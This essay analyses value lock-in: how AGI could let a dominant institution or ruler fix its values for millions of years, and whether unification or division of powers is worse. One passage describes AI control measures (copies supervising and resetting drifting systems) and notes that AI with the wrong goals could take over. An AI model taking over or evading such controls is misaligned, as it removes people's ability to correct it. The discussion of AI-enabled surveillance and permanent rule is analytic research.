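Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let an institution pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean only AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They assume the institution starts with no military or economic equal, which makes it close to what Bostrom calls a singleton.

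The institution first has to record its values in detail. Writing is a poor way to do this, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technology invented later. An AI could instead talk to the founders at length about how to settle odd cases, and then answer on their behalf. If scientists learn to copy a human brain into a computer, copies of the founders could answer instead.

Computers occasionally corrupt what they store, but an institution can keep several copies of each digit and go with the majority. If each copy has a one per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000 with three copies, once in 100,000 with five, and once in two billion with eleven. Calculations need similar protection, but the extra hardware needed for each step only doubles when a calculation grows from a million steps to a trillion.

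This works only if the errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. The institution would therefore keep its records, AI systems and tools in many places across the Earth, and later across space, and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters pose an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. An institution run by AI should do better, because computers don't catch diseases and can run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid blocks out the sun.

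The AI systems also have to be loyal, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI will have the goals its makers intended. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than developers do today, because it could forbid everyone else to use better AI and then take as long as it liked to examine each system. A rough match might also be enough, since founders might prefer an AI that mostly shares their values to many generations of descendants who each drift a little further away. If the effort fails completely, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with the wrong goals to take over, so failure probably wouldn't bring back a world of changing human governments.

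A loyal system might still change its aims as it learns about the world. Error correction can't prevent this, because the computer is working properly. For hard decisions, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI, tell them only what they need to know, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them compare their conclusions. Other copies could supervise long-running systems and reset any whose aims had shifted. If some argument kept persuading the AI to abandon its values, the institution could keep every system from encountering that argument again or, in the extreme case, stop philosophy altogether.

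The institution also has to control everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues think it could afford to assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more. But Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to watch people so closely. It might only need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space that it didn't yet control.

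Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society that stopped changing altogether could achieve it. To last for trillions of years, a society would have to travel to other stars. Colonies too far apart to consult each other could carry the same values and an agreed procedure for settling any differences if they met again. Aliens might interfere, though probably not for billions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and are more confident that the probability is at least 20 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues are judging whether such stability is possible, and don't estimate how likely anyone is to bring it about.

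### Lock-in escape velocity

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought's MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make its values permanent. It writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. Police and military robots obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to that AGI. To check that newer machines still follow the constitution's original meaning, the government reloads the first version of the AGI and asks it. MacAskill compares this to replacing the US Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

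A government wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use that time to find ways to stay for another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. After 20 such steps, they would have ruled for about ten million years.

This works only if the risk of losing power falls along the way. If the leaders had a five per cent chance of failure at every step, they would have only a 36 per cent chance of completing all 20 steps. If the risk started at five per cent and halved with each step, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of never losing power.

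Values can get a head start in this way without a dictatorship. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have given theirs one. Their constitution has kept recognisably liberal values in force for more than two centuries, and AI may go on to enforce those values if the United States wins the race to superintelligence. Assadi quotes John Adams's 1787 remark that American institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years".

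### Whether a world government would decay

Hanson doubts that immortality would keep anyone's values the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it rots as programmers add features and adapt it to new hardware, and parts that were once separate come to depend on each other. Changes get more expensive until the owners discard the program and write a new one.

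In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether global institutions would decay in the same way. Legal codes also become tangled, older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. He also cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues as evidence that premodern states decayed with time. *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online dialogue, suggests that an organisation without rivals might get worse until it is barely competent enough to survive, then collapse when two crises strike at once.

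Rot makes a system harder to change, so a rotting government might keep its values until it collapsed. Hanson's examples also differ from an order run by machines, because an empire can't be restored from a copy made before it declined. An order that stopped inventing things would avoid the new features and hardware that make software rot. But if it stopped before learning to travel between stars, it would lose nearly all of the cosmic endowment, even if its values were excellent.

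Permanence requires an extremely low risk of collapse. For a unified order to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to be about 1 in 14 million per century. No human institution has been nearly that reliable. But a collapse might be temporary if copies of the original AI survived and could rebuild.

Hanson also expects any civilisation from Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he doesn't think the question is whether values could last forever. But a billion years is long enough to settle and use a great many galaxies, and Finnveden and colleagues would still count values that lasted that long as locked in.

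Finnveden and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that every institution that thinks hard enough about ethics may end up behaving in much the same way. If so, an order could keep a wide range of other values only by refusing to think about some questions. This would be reassuring if most rulers were curious about ethics, but a ruler who was afraid of changing his mind could still ban the subject.

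### What rivals can correct

Machines that never die and police that never rebel would preserve a single country's values as well as a world government's. The main difference under a world government is that there would be no outsiders.

A unified order would lose the outside corrections that Bostrom listed, including foreign intervention, emigration and the example of a better-run neighbour. Some of these have had large effects. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while isolated, but reversed this policy after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A totalitarian state could shield its future leaders from such comparisons, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government wouldn't face this dilemma, so Caplan calls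 movement towards one "the great danger".

Having no rivals also makes the technical work easier. A unified order can ban research that might unsettle its values and spend decades examining one AI system, while a country in an arms race can't easily do either.

Herb Kahler, a reader of Caplan's post, argued that unity could also make tyranny less likely, because would-be despots need an outside enemy to justify taking extraordinary powers and a world government would have none. *Extreme power concentration* raises the related possibility that rulers who were certain to stay in power would have less reason to torture dissidents or restrict speech. But 80,000 Hours doesn't find this very convincing, since rulers may be spiteful or fanatical. Even if secure rulers did govern mildly, they could still hold the wrong values permanently.

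The historical evidence that rivals correct errors is mixed. In its favour, foreign armies ended several of the worst regimes of the twentieth century within a few years. Hanson notes that industries with many diverse firms keep innovating, while those with only a few firms innovate much less. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak government in the past left room for competition, which helped cultures adapt.

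But a culture can be well adapted without being good, as the culture of the malnourished early farmers was. Outside intervention can also destroy minority values instead of correcting bad ones. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

Some corrections also owe little to rivals. Stalin's death seems to have done more than foreign pressure to reduce the killing in the Soviet Union. South Korea has been much richer and freer than North Korea for decades, but North Korea has not followed its example, and North Koreans can rarely leave.

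Rivals therefore seem to correct a state's bad values mainly when those values weaken it or frighten its neighbours enough to fight. A state that is wrong about ethics but strong and peaceful may never face much pressure to change. Losing outside correction is a real drawback of unification, but probably a smaller one than one might think from a list of defeated dictators.

### Lock-in without unification

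Defence-dominance could make values permanent in a divided civilisation too. Values could also become permanent if rulers lived forever. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Even if people still die, they could design their successors. Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, it could stop once each generation chooses the values of the next. A government that designs its citizens to support it won't need to watch them. Individuals might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could choose to become so certain of their beliefs that no evidence would ever change them.

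Rival powers could make a treaty permanent by building all their police and military machines to enforce it. Each side would need a way to verify that the other's machines would enforce the treaty. Division can also become permanent. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of independent groups that send colonists in different directions until they can no longer coordinate.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* objected that immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight until natural selection left only some of them. If that is right, a divided order would take longer to settle, and *p* would be larger. But selection might eventually leave only the values that are best at winning. If *x*, the term for values that competition wears away, already includes that loss, counting it as lock-in too would count it twice.

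Only the lock-ins that rivals would have prevented or undone count towards *p*. If a unified order has a 50 per cent chance of making flawed values permanent, and pressure from rivals would prevent or undo a fifth of those lock-ins, the chance under a divided order is 40 per cent, so *p* is 10 percentage points.

The table shows how *p* changes with the share of lock-ins that rivals would prevent. The last column shows how much rivals would have to waste on conflict for unification to be worth the risk, if severity is 0.99, unity has no other drawbacks and the chance of survival is the same either way.

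| Lock-ins that rivals would prevent | Flawed lock-in if divided | Flawed lock-in if unified | *p* | Conflict waste needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5% | 50% | 2.5 points | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 16% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25 points | 33% |

The table is based on the assumption that a lock-in is equally severe under either order. A divided order might leave some territory to people with better values, which would make a lock-in less severe.

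The difference can also shrink over time. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Suppose the chance of lock-in is two per cent per century under a unified order and one per cent under a divided one. After 100 centuries, the probabilities of lock-in are 87 and 63 per cent, a gap of 23 points. After 1,000 centuries, both are practically certain. Unification would then mainly make lock-in happen sooner. A delay could still be very valuable if people used it to improve their values, but the delay alone would matter very little on a cosmic scale.

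### Published estimates

Few researchers have put numbers on any of this, and most of their numbers measure something other than *p*.

For the next century, 80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 25 per cent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone will try it, and a five per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. Together these give a risk of stable totalitarianism of about 0.3 per cent. 80,000 Hours set the chance of success low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. If a world government already existed, there would be no rest of the world to resist, so the chance of success should be higher. Raising it to 25 per cent would bring the total risk to about 1.6 per cent, an increase (*p*) of a little over one percentage point. This estimate covers only totalitarian regimes and only one century.

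Caplan's estimates for a divided world and a unified one differ by almost 25 percentage points. He also considered cheap genetic screening for personality traits, which could help a regime choose obedient subjects. With such screening, his overall probability of five per cent would fall to three if people kept their reproductive freedom and rise to ten under extensive government regulation. By his estimates, the number of independent countries matters more than who controls that technology.

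MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average, so it falls when events settle something that was open. The expected fall could reflect a one-in-three chance that everything will be settled, or certainty that a smaller part will be.

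This figure isn't a probability of lock-in, and it doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, since making a just constitution permanent could reduce the variance as much as making a tyranny permanent. It also averages over unified and divided worlds, so nobody can calculate *p* from it. MacAskill estimates a more than one in three chance that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will start within ten years. That estimate also averages over both kinds of world, so it can't give us *p* either. An intelligence explosion could produce many of the technologies needed for lock-in in quick succession, whether or not the world had unified.

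The best guess for *p* therefore depends on when unification happens. If powers already hold distant star systems that nobody can capture, rivals would undo few bad lock-ins, and *p* is probably no more than a few percentage points. If everyone still lives within reach of everyone else's weapons and ideas, outside pressure could undo many more, and a *p* of ten points or even Caplan's 25 is plausible. A war is also most likely to kill everyone in that early period, so unification would protect civilisation most when it also added the most risk of lock-in.

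## How much value the wrong values would lose

The four-step argument assumes that locking in flawed values would waste nearly everything. But "flawed values" could mean a decent society with one blind spot or a dictator who enjoys torture, and the severity, *L*, differs greatly between the two.

### Three flawed societies

Imagine a republic that covers every inhabited planet. Its citizens are free, healthy and happy, and its founders tried sincerely to get ethics right. But the founders decided that digital minds are tools with no interests, and wrote this into a constitution that nobody can amend. Digital minds do nearly all the work and outnumber the citizens a million to one. They don't suffer, but their lives contain almost nothing good. *L* might be 0.1 if the citizens' lives are most of what matters, or 0.99 if digital minds could have had lives as good as anyone's.

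*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) describes this as one of many possible mistakes. Giving digital minds full voting rights could be the opposite mistake, because they could soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. A liberal society might also ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

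In another scenario, a few hundred founders control all the machines and serve only themselves. Everyone else lives comfortably on Earth, which takes almost none of the founders' resources, and the founders use the other stars for palaces, monuments and extremely long lives. On a linear view, *L* could be 0.5 if they gave half of their stars to good causes, and almost 1 if they gave nothing. On a diminishing view, it could be as low as 0.2, since billions of people are still living well. 80,000 Hours points out that such rulers, even if kind, would leave everyone else without political power and might never question their own moral blind spots.

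Finally, an immortal ruler might enjoy other people's pain. In an introduction published with *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill tentatively gives bads such as suffering 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. If the ruler spends one per cent of all resources on torment and wastes the rest, *L* is between 1.04 and 1.10. If he spends everything on torment, *L* is between 5 and 11.

### Whether the best uses are far better than the rest

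The case for near-total loss relies heavily on the Extremity of the Best hypothesis. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule.

The precise version of the hypothesis compares two averages over the ways a surviving civilisation might use resources, weighted by how likely each use is. The first average covers uses that are at least 90 per cent as efficient as the very best. The second covers uses that do some good but fall clearly short, so it leaves out harmful uses and roughly the top one in a thousand. The hypothesis is true if the average for these ordinary good uses is less than a thousandth of the average for the best ones. A regime that used its resources in an ordinary way would then have an *L*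 above 0.999.

How much value the wrong values would lose depends on how people are likely to use resources, and people usually have reasons for what they build. Even if almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, that doesn't show the loss would be large. MacAskill and Assadi point out that almost no arrangement of matter is a working car either, but General Motors still makes cars.

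Reports of extreme experiences are better evidence. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic seizures might be worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that Russell or Dostoevsky would have made the trade, but still think the reports reflect how extreme the experiences were.

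Evidence against the hypothesis comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. According to the Weber–Fechner law, perceived intensity grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each tenfold increase in a light's intensity adds the same amount of perceived brightness. Sound and weight roughly follow this law too, and there is some indication that pleasant feelings do. If so, devoting more resources to a pleasure soon stops making it much better.

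Both kinds of evidence could be right if the law holds within each kind of experience but some kinds are far better than others. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding one baby may be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also compare ten years that are all as good as the best experiences of your life with three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. They think the ten good years are better, or at least not clearly worse. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so this suggests that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as the best experiences people have now.

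But we may lack the imagination to judge this. Evolution also had little reason to make great joy as easy to produce as terrible pain, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Minds designed to be happy might feel much greater joy. If beauty or knowledge matters as well as pleasure, it is even harder to say how much better the best uses could be. MacAskill and Assadi therefore remain agnostic.

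The four-step argument doesn't depend on a factor of a thousand, though. If the best uses are only ten times as good as what a flawed regime would do, *L* is 0.9. With conflict waste of three per cent, the break-even probability is 3.3 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent for a factor of a thousand. Even a factor of two gives an *L* of 0.5 and a break-even probability of six per cent. The test with the three days is evidence against a factor of a thousand, but not against a factor of ten.

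A bigger problem is that a future without a lock-in may also fall far short of the best. Suppose that future would achieve ten per cent of the best possible value, and a flawed regime would achieve two per cent. The regime would fall 98 per cent short of the best, but the loss that matters for the choice is measured against the future without a lock-in, and that loss is 80 per cent. If the regime would achieve eight per cent, the loss would be only 20 per cent. A near-total loss therefore requires that free people would find the best uses, or something close to them, and that the flawed regime wouldn't.

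### How fragile value is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future could lose all its worth by missing one part of human values. He imagines a mind that has all our values except a dislike of boredom, so it replays one perfect experience forever. Another mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them.

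He claims that any one of several flaws would be fatal, but not that every flaw would be. His *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would matter most. *Complexity of value*, an online encyclopedia entry, compares the problem to dialling a friend's number with one of the ten digits wrong, which doesn't reach someone 90 per cent like the friend.

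In a simple model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78 but is worth only 0.02. With five factors that are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, while one that just makes the top thousandth is worth about 0.48. The average future is therefore worth less than a tenth as much as a very good one.

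In this model, the loss is near-total only if some factor falls close to zero. A regime that scores 0.9 on diversity and 1 on everything else loses a tenth of the value. Removing consciousness would presumably reduce a factor to zero, but it is less clear that banning a few valuable pleasures would.

In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith looks for a general argument that small errors in values are disastrous. The closest he has found runs roughly as follows. Two slightly different sets of goals favour similar choices among familiar options, but a very powerful agent can search a much larger range of options, where the two sets favour different choices. The option that best serves the wrong goals is then no better, judged by the right goals, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless.

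Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because it doesn't explain when and why the two sets of goals diverge. He also repeats the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are all quite specific kinds of small difference. Leaving out consciousness, for example, is a small change to a list of values but hugely changes the result.

The argument also seems to prove too much. It was meant for machines, but people's values differ too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences unconnected to reality. If small differences in values ruin everything, their ideal future is worthless to Yudkowsky, and almost anyone's ideal future is worthless to almost everyone else. Even reading a book that changed your mind slightly might make your new ideal future worthless by your old values.

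Carlsmith thinks there are many ways to question the premises, and that plenty of humans would do far better with the universe than a machine that turned everything into paperclips. So, at least for human rulers, the step from "slightly different" to "no better than random" is the doubtful one. That step is most convincing for a regime that pushes one simple goal as far as it will go, while a regime that lets billions of people pursue their own projects is much less likely to end up with something worthless.

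### Why the loss might be smaller

The hundred billion free and happy people in the discussion of diminishing value live in what MacAskill and his co-authors call *common-sense utopia*. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

MacAskill and Assadi's common-sense intuition is that no future is so good that a 0.1 per cent chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill use illustrative values for common-sense utopia of 0.8 on a view with a low ceiling and 0.0001 on a linear view. A regime that stayed in the solar system forever would therefore have an *L* of 0.2 on the first view and 0.9999 on the second.

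A low ceiling on value is harder to defend than it seems. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains many alien civilisations, everything humanity could ever do is a tiny part of the total. A small enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so value would be almost linear for us. Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to apply the ceiling only to the difference that humanity makes. Common-sense utopia may also look close to perfect only because we haven't reached it yet. People often think that one more thing would make their lives nearly ideal, then raise their standards when they get it.

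A consensus on the wrong values might still lose little value, because people's values overlap. Nearly everyone wants less pain, more friendship and some freedom. Philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists of good experiences, satisfied desires or a list of goods such as knowledge, but today much the same things, such as health and education, promote well-being under all three theories.

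That agreement may not last once people can design minds from scratch. They could make beings that feel constant bliss and know nothing, which would be wonderful on one theory and nearly worthless on another. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but that taken to extremes, utilitarian morality would lead to a universe full of rats on heroin, and religious morality to everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

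Many moral views also condemn the present world for incompatible reasons. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, socialists see extreme inequality, and environmentalists see the destruction of species. A permanent consensus would settle many such questions, probably some of them wrongly. Such a consensus would be safer if it settled only questions on which people already agree.

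A selfish faction could do more good than one might expect because it would be so rich. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers an argument in which a person's satisfaction is the sum of what they get from spending on themselves and what they get from spending on moral causes. Each extra unit spent on personal luxury adds less satisfaction than the one before, while each extra unit spent on moral causes adds the same amount.

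For example, suppose a ruler's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of the number of star systems he keeps, plus a billionth of the number he devotes to moral causes. If he already keeps *x* systems, keeping one more adds about 1/*x* to his satisfaction, which falls below a billionth once he has a billion systems. He therefore devotes the rest to moral causes. With 10²² systems in total, he keeps one part in ten trillion.

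MacAskill and Assadi give several reasons to doubt that this would happen. Some selfish desires don't fade, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies the way other people collect stamps. A group of founders might also compete forever to be the richest. A sole ruler would have no reason to compete, because he would already be the richest.

His moral wishes could be mistaken too, in which case he might fill most of the universe with temples to his god. A ruler with no moral wishes would give away nothing. Such people may be rare in the general population, but we can't infer from that how rare they are among people who win total power.

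### Futures worse than an empty universe

The view that value has a ceiling makes common-sense utopia look better, but also makes cruelty look worse. MacAskill and Assadi describe an *infernotopia*, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Making the infernotopia ten times larger seems to make it much worse, perhaps ten times worse, whereas making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it anything like ten times better. However bad the infernotopia was, one could apparently always make it twice as bad by making it bigger.

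If the value of good outcomes has a low upper limit and there is no limit to how bad outcomes can get, the difference between rule by a slightly flawed republic and rule by a selfish faction may matter much less than even a remote chance of a cruel ruler.

Small amounts of cruelty can also spoil a mostly good future. Suppose that goods and bads have equal limits and we add them up separately. A single star system of happy people, as in common-sense utopia, gets more than halfway to the limit on goods, and by the same reasoning a single system's worth of misery gets more than halfway to the limit on bads. A civilisation that flourished in all 10²² systems would then lose more than half its value if one part in 10²² of what it produced was bad.

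Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling avoids this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill show that it also has a strange result. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out some larger number of happy galaxies, adding one happy star system takes the future from no better than extinction to nearly ideal.

People with linear values avoid both problems, although they have to accept that common-sense utopia is almost worthless compared with what is possible. For them, a little cruelty does limited harm. If a regime used one per cent of its resources for torment and the other 99 per cent well, *L* would be between 0.05 and 0.11 using MacAskill's weights.

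### Whether total power goes to ruthless people

How much value would be lost depends a lot on who takes power. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power would have other bad traits, and that power might corrupt even those who started with good intentions. It also mentions the opposite possibility, that someone might take power reluctantly, for instance to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI, but doesn't find this very convincing.

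In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann make a detailed case for worrying about cruel leaders. They focus on narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Mao enjoyed watching torture, and Hitler ordered that the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 be hanged from piano wire, then repeatedly watched a film of the hangings.

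A list of the worst dictators can't show how often people who win absolute power are cruel. Althaus and Baumann name autocrats who seem to have been much better people, including Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. They say they are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders increase long-term risks, and they describe the evidence for this as fairly weak.

Nai and Toros collected more systematic evidence in *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020). More than 1,800 scholars rated 157 leaders who had competed in elections around the world, 14 of whom had autocratic tendencies. Those 14 scored lower than the others on agreeableness and higher on dark traits such as narcissism. But scholars may give worse personality scores to leaders whose politics they dislike. The leaders had also all run for election, and someone who seized total power by force could be quite different.

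The best evidence against selection comes from ordinary workplaces. In *People with disagreeable personalities*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) measured students' personalities and, about 14 years later, their power at work. In both of their studies, with 457 and 214 people, those who had been selfish, combative and manipulative had no more power than anyone else. This held even in organisations with a combative culture. Sociable and assertive people did gain more power.

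Anderson and colleagues also found that this was because disagreeable people gained power by intimidating others but lost about as much by being less generous. This is reassuring only if future rulers still need people to like them. According to 80,000 Hours, advanced AI could let a small group seize a government without help from other people. If so, intimidation might still work, while a lack of friends would no longer hurt them much.

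It is also unclear how much power changes people. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review of research from several fields, concludes that power can lead ordinary people to abuse it, and that grandiose narcissists are more likely to seek power and to get it. *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than having power did. Keeping dangerous people out of office would help if personality matters more, but if power itself corrupts, even a carefully chosen ruler could become dangerous after a few centuries.

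The evidence gives some reason to expect that a violent contest for total power would favour ruthless people, but it doesn't show how strongly. The evidence that it would favour cruel people is weaker still. A ruthless person may hurt others only to win, and stop once nobody can threaten him. If he then wasted everything on himself, *L* would be close to 1. *L* would be likely to far exceed 1 only if the ruler wanted suffering for its own sake, or used it to punish enemies he no longer had reason to fear.

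### What this does to the break-even probability

The table shows how much extra lock-in risk would be worth accepting in different cases, if value is linear and unity has no other good or bad effects. In the table, bads count ten times as much as goods.

| What becomes permanent | *L* | Break-even if conflict wastes 3% | Break-even if conflict wastes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good society with a minor flaw | 0.1 | 30% | 100% |
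| A good society that misses half of what matters | 0.5 | 6% | 20% |
| A faction that wastes nearly everything on itself | 0.99 | 3% | 10% |
| A cruel ruler who uses a tenth of resources for torment and wastes the rest | 2 | 1.5% | 5% |
| A cruel ruler who uses everything for torment | 11 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Nobody knows in advance which of these will result, so the calculation needs an average. Suppose *L* is 0.3 for a flawed consensus, 0.9 for a selfish faction and 5 for a cruel ruler. If powers unite by treaty, any flawed lock-in that follows might have a 90 per cent chance of being a consensus, nine per cent of being a faction and one per cent of being a cruel ruler. The average *L* is then 0.4, and with three per cent waste the break-even probability is about 7.5 per cent.

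If one side wins by conquest, the chances might instead be 10, 70 and 20 per cent. The average *L* then rises to about 1.7, and the break-even probability falls to 1.8 per cent. Cruel rulers account for 60 per cent of that average *L*, despite having only a 20 per cent chance of winning. These probabilities are invented, but the result would be similar for any numbers that made cruel rulers much more common after a conquest. A conquest would probably also make lock-in more likely, raising *p* as the break-even probability falls.

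People with diminishing values can't simply use the rows with a low *L*, because a low ceiling on value shrinks the saving from peace much faster than it shrinks the severity. Their break-even probability therefore falls close to zero.

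## Whether one winner is worse than many shares

The break-even calculations compare a flawed lock-in with a future that would otherwise go well, but the powers in a divided order can have bad values too. Suppose ten equal powers share the cosmic endowment, and only one would use its resources well. The other nine would do no harm but would create nothing of value. If the powers stay separate, a tenth of all resources is certain to be used well. If a fair lottery gives everything to one power, there is a one in ten chance that all the resources are used well.

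With linear value, both options are worth 0.1 on average, though the lottery is riskier. If rivalry wastes 20 per cent of resources, the good power has only 0.08 left to use well, while the lottery is still worth 0.1. Unification is then the better choice, even though nine times out of ten it gives everything to a power with the wrong values.

A fair lottery adds no expected loss from bad values. Its 90 per cent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 0.9, and division also loses 0.9 because nine of the ten powers waste what they have. Any saving from peace is therefore enough to justify the lottery. This is a serious problem for the four-step argument, because anyone who follows it will compare a saving of 0.2 with the lottery's whole expected loss of 0.9, and the saving will look small.

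Brian Tomasik makes a similar point in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. He imagines a faction that wants only paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants only staples. If both have linear values and fighting uses up no resources, neither has any reason to prefer a guaranteed two-to-one split to a winner-take-all contest with the same odds.

### When value diminishes

The tie between division and the lottery disappears if each extra unit of resources adds less value than the last. Suppose the value of the future is the square root of the share of resources that goes to good use. A tenth of the resources then produces about 0.32 of the possible value, and wasting a fifth of that tenth on conflict lowers this by only about 11 per cent, to 0.28. The lottery is worth only 0.1, because it gives the good power a one-in-ten chance of everything and otherwise nothing. Division is therefore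 worth nearly three times as much, and conflict would have to waste 90 per cent of resources to make the two equal.

Division can still be better than the lottery if returns diminish more slowly than this. If doubling the resources multiplied value by 1.87 instead of 2, division would be slightly better even with 20 per cent waste. The objection therefore depends on value being linear in resources, or very close to it.

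A few people might have the opposite kind of values. Tomasik describes someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would then give only a quarter of the possible value, so this person would prefer a 50% chance of getting all of it to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such values are rare.

Even with diminishing value, division can be worse than the lottery, because some of the powers may be cruel. Suppose one of the nine other powers produces suffering as efficiently as the good power produces happiness, and that we add up good and bad separately. If the badness of suffering is linear, division is still much better. If it also follows a square root, division guarantees 0.28 of good and 0.28 of bad, while the lottery gives a one in ten chance of the best outcome and a one in ten chance of the worst. Both options then have an expected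 value of zero. If suffering also counts twice as much as happiness, the lottery is better, at −0.1 against −0.28 for division.

### Why the lottery would probably be unfair

The ten powers would probably refuse to hold a lottery. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that most people would much rather have certain power over their own life than a ten per cent chance of power over ten people's lives. A ruler who mainly wants to be safe and comfortable has no reason to stake a tenth of the universe on a chance of the rest. This preference is self-interested, so it doesn't show that a lottery would be worse for the world. But it does suggest that if one power ends up with everything, it will usually have got there by force or by outmanoeuvring the others.

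A contest like that might not give each power a chance of winning equal to its share. With linear value and 20 per cent waste from conflict under division, unification is better only if the good power's chance of winning is above eight per cent. If the contest permanently destroyed a tenth of all resources, the good power would need a chance of nearly nine per cent. It might have only a five per cent chance, perhaps because ruthless rivals used methods that it refused to use. Division would then be better, even if the contest destroyed nothing, unless conflict under division wasted more than half of all resources.

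The odds could also favour the good power, because other powers might prefer to join a side that would treat them well after it won. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, but even a modest bias can outweigh the usual estimates of conflict waste. If rivalry wastes three per cent, a fall in the good power's chance of winning from ten to 9.7 per cent would cancel the benefit of peace.

### Trade between people who disagree about ethics

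Rival powers can also trade, and so do better than their separate shares suggest. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives one per cent of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the sacrifice without the deal, but both think the deal makes the world better.

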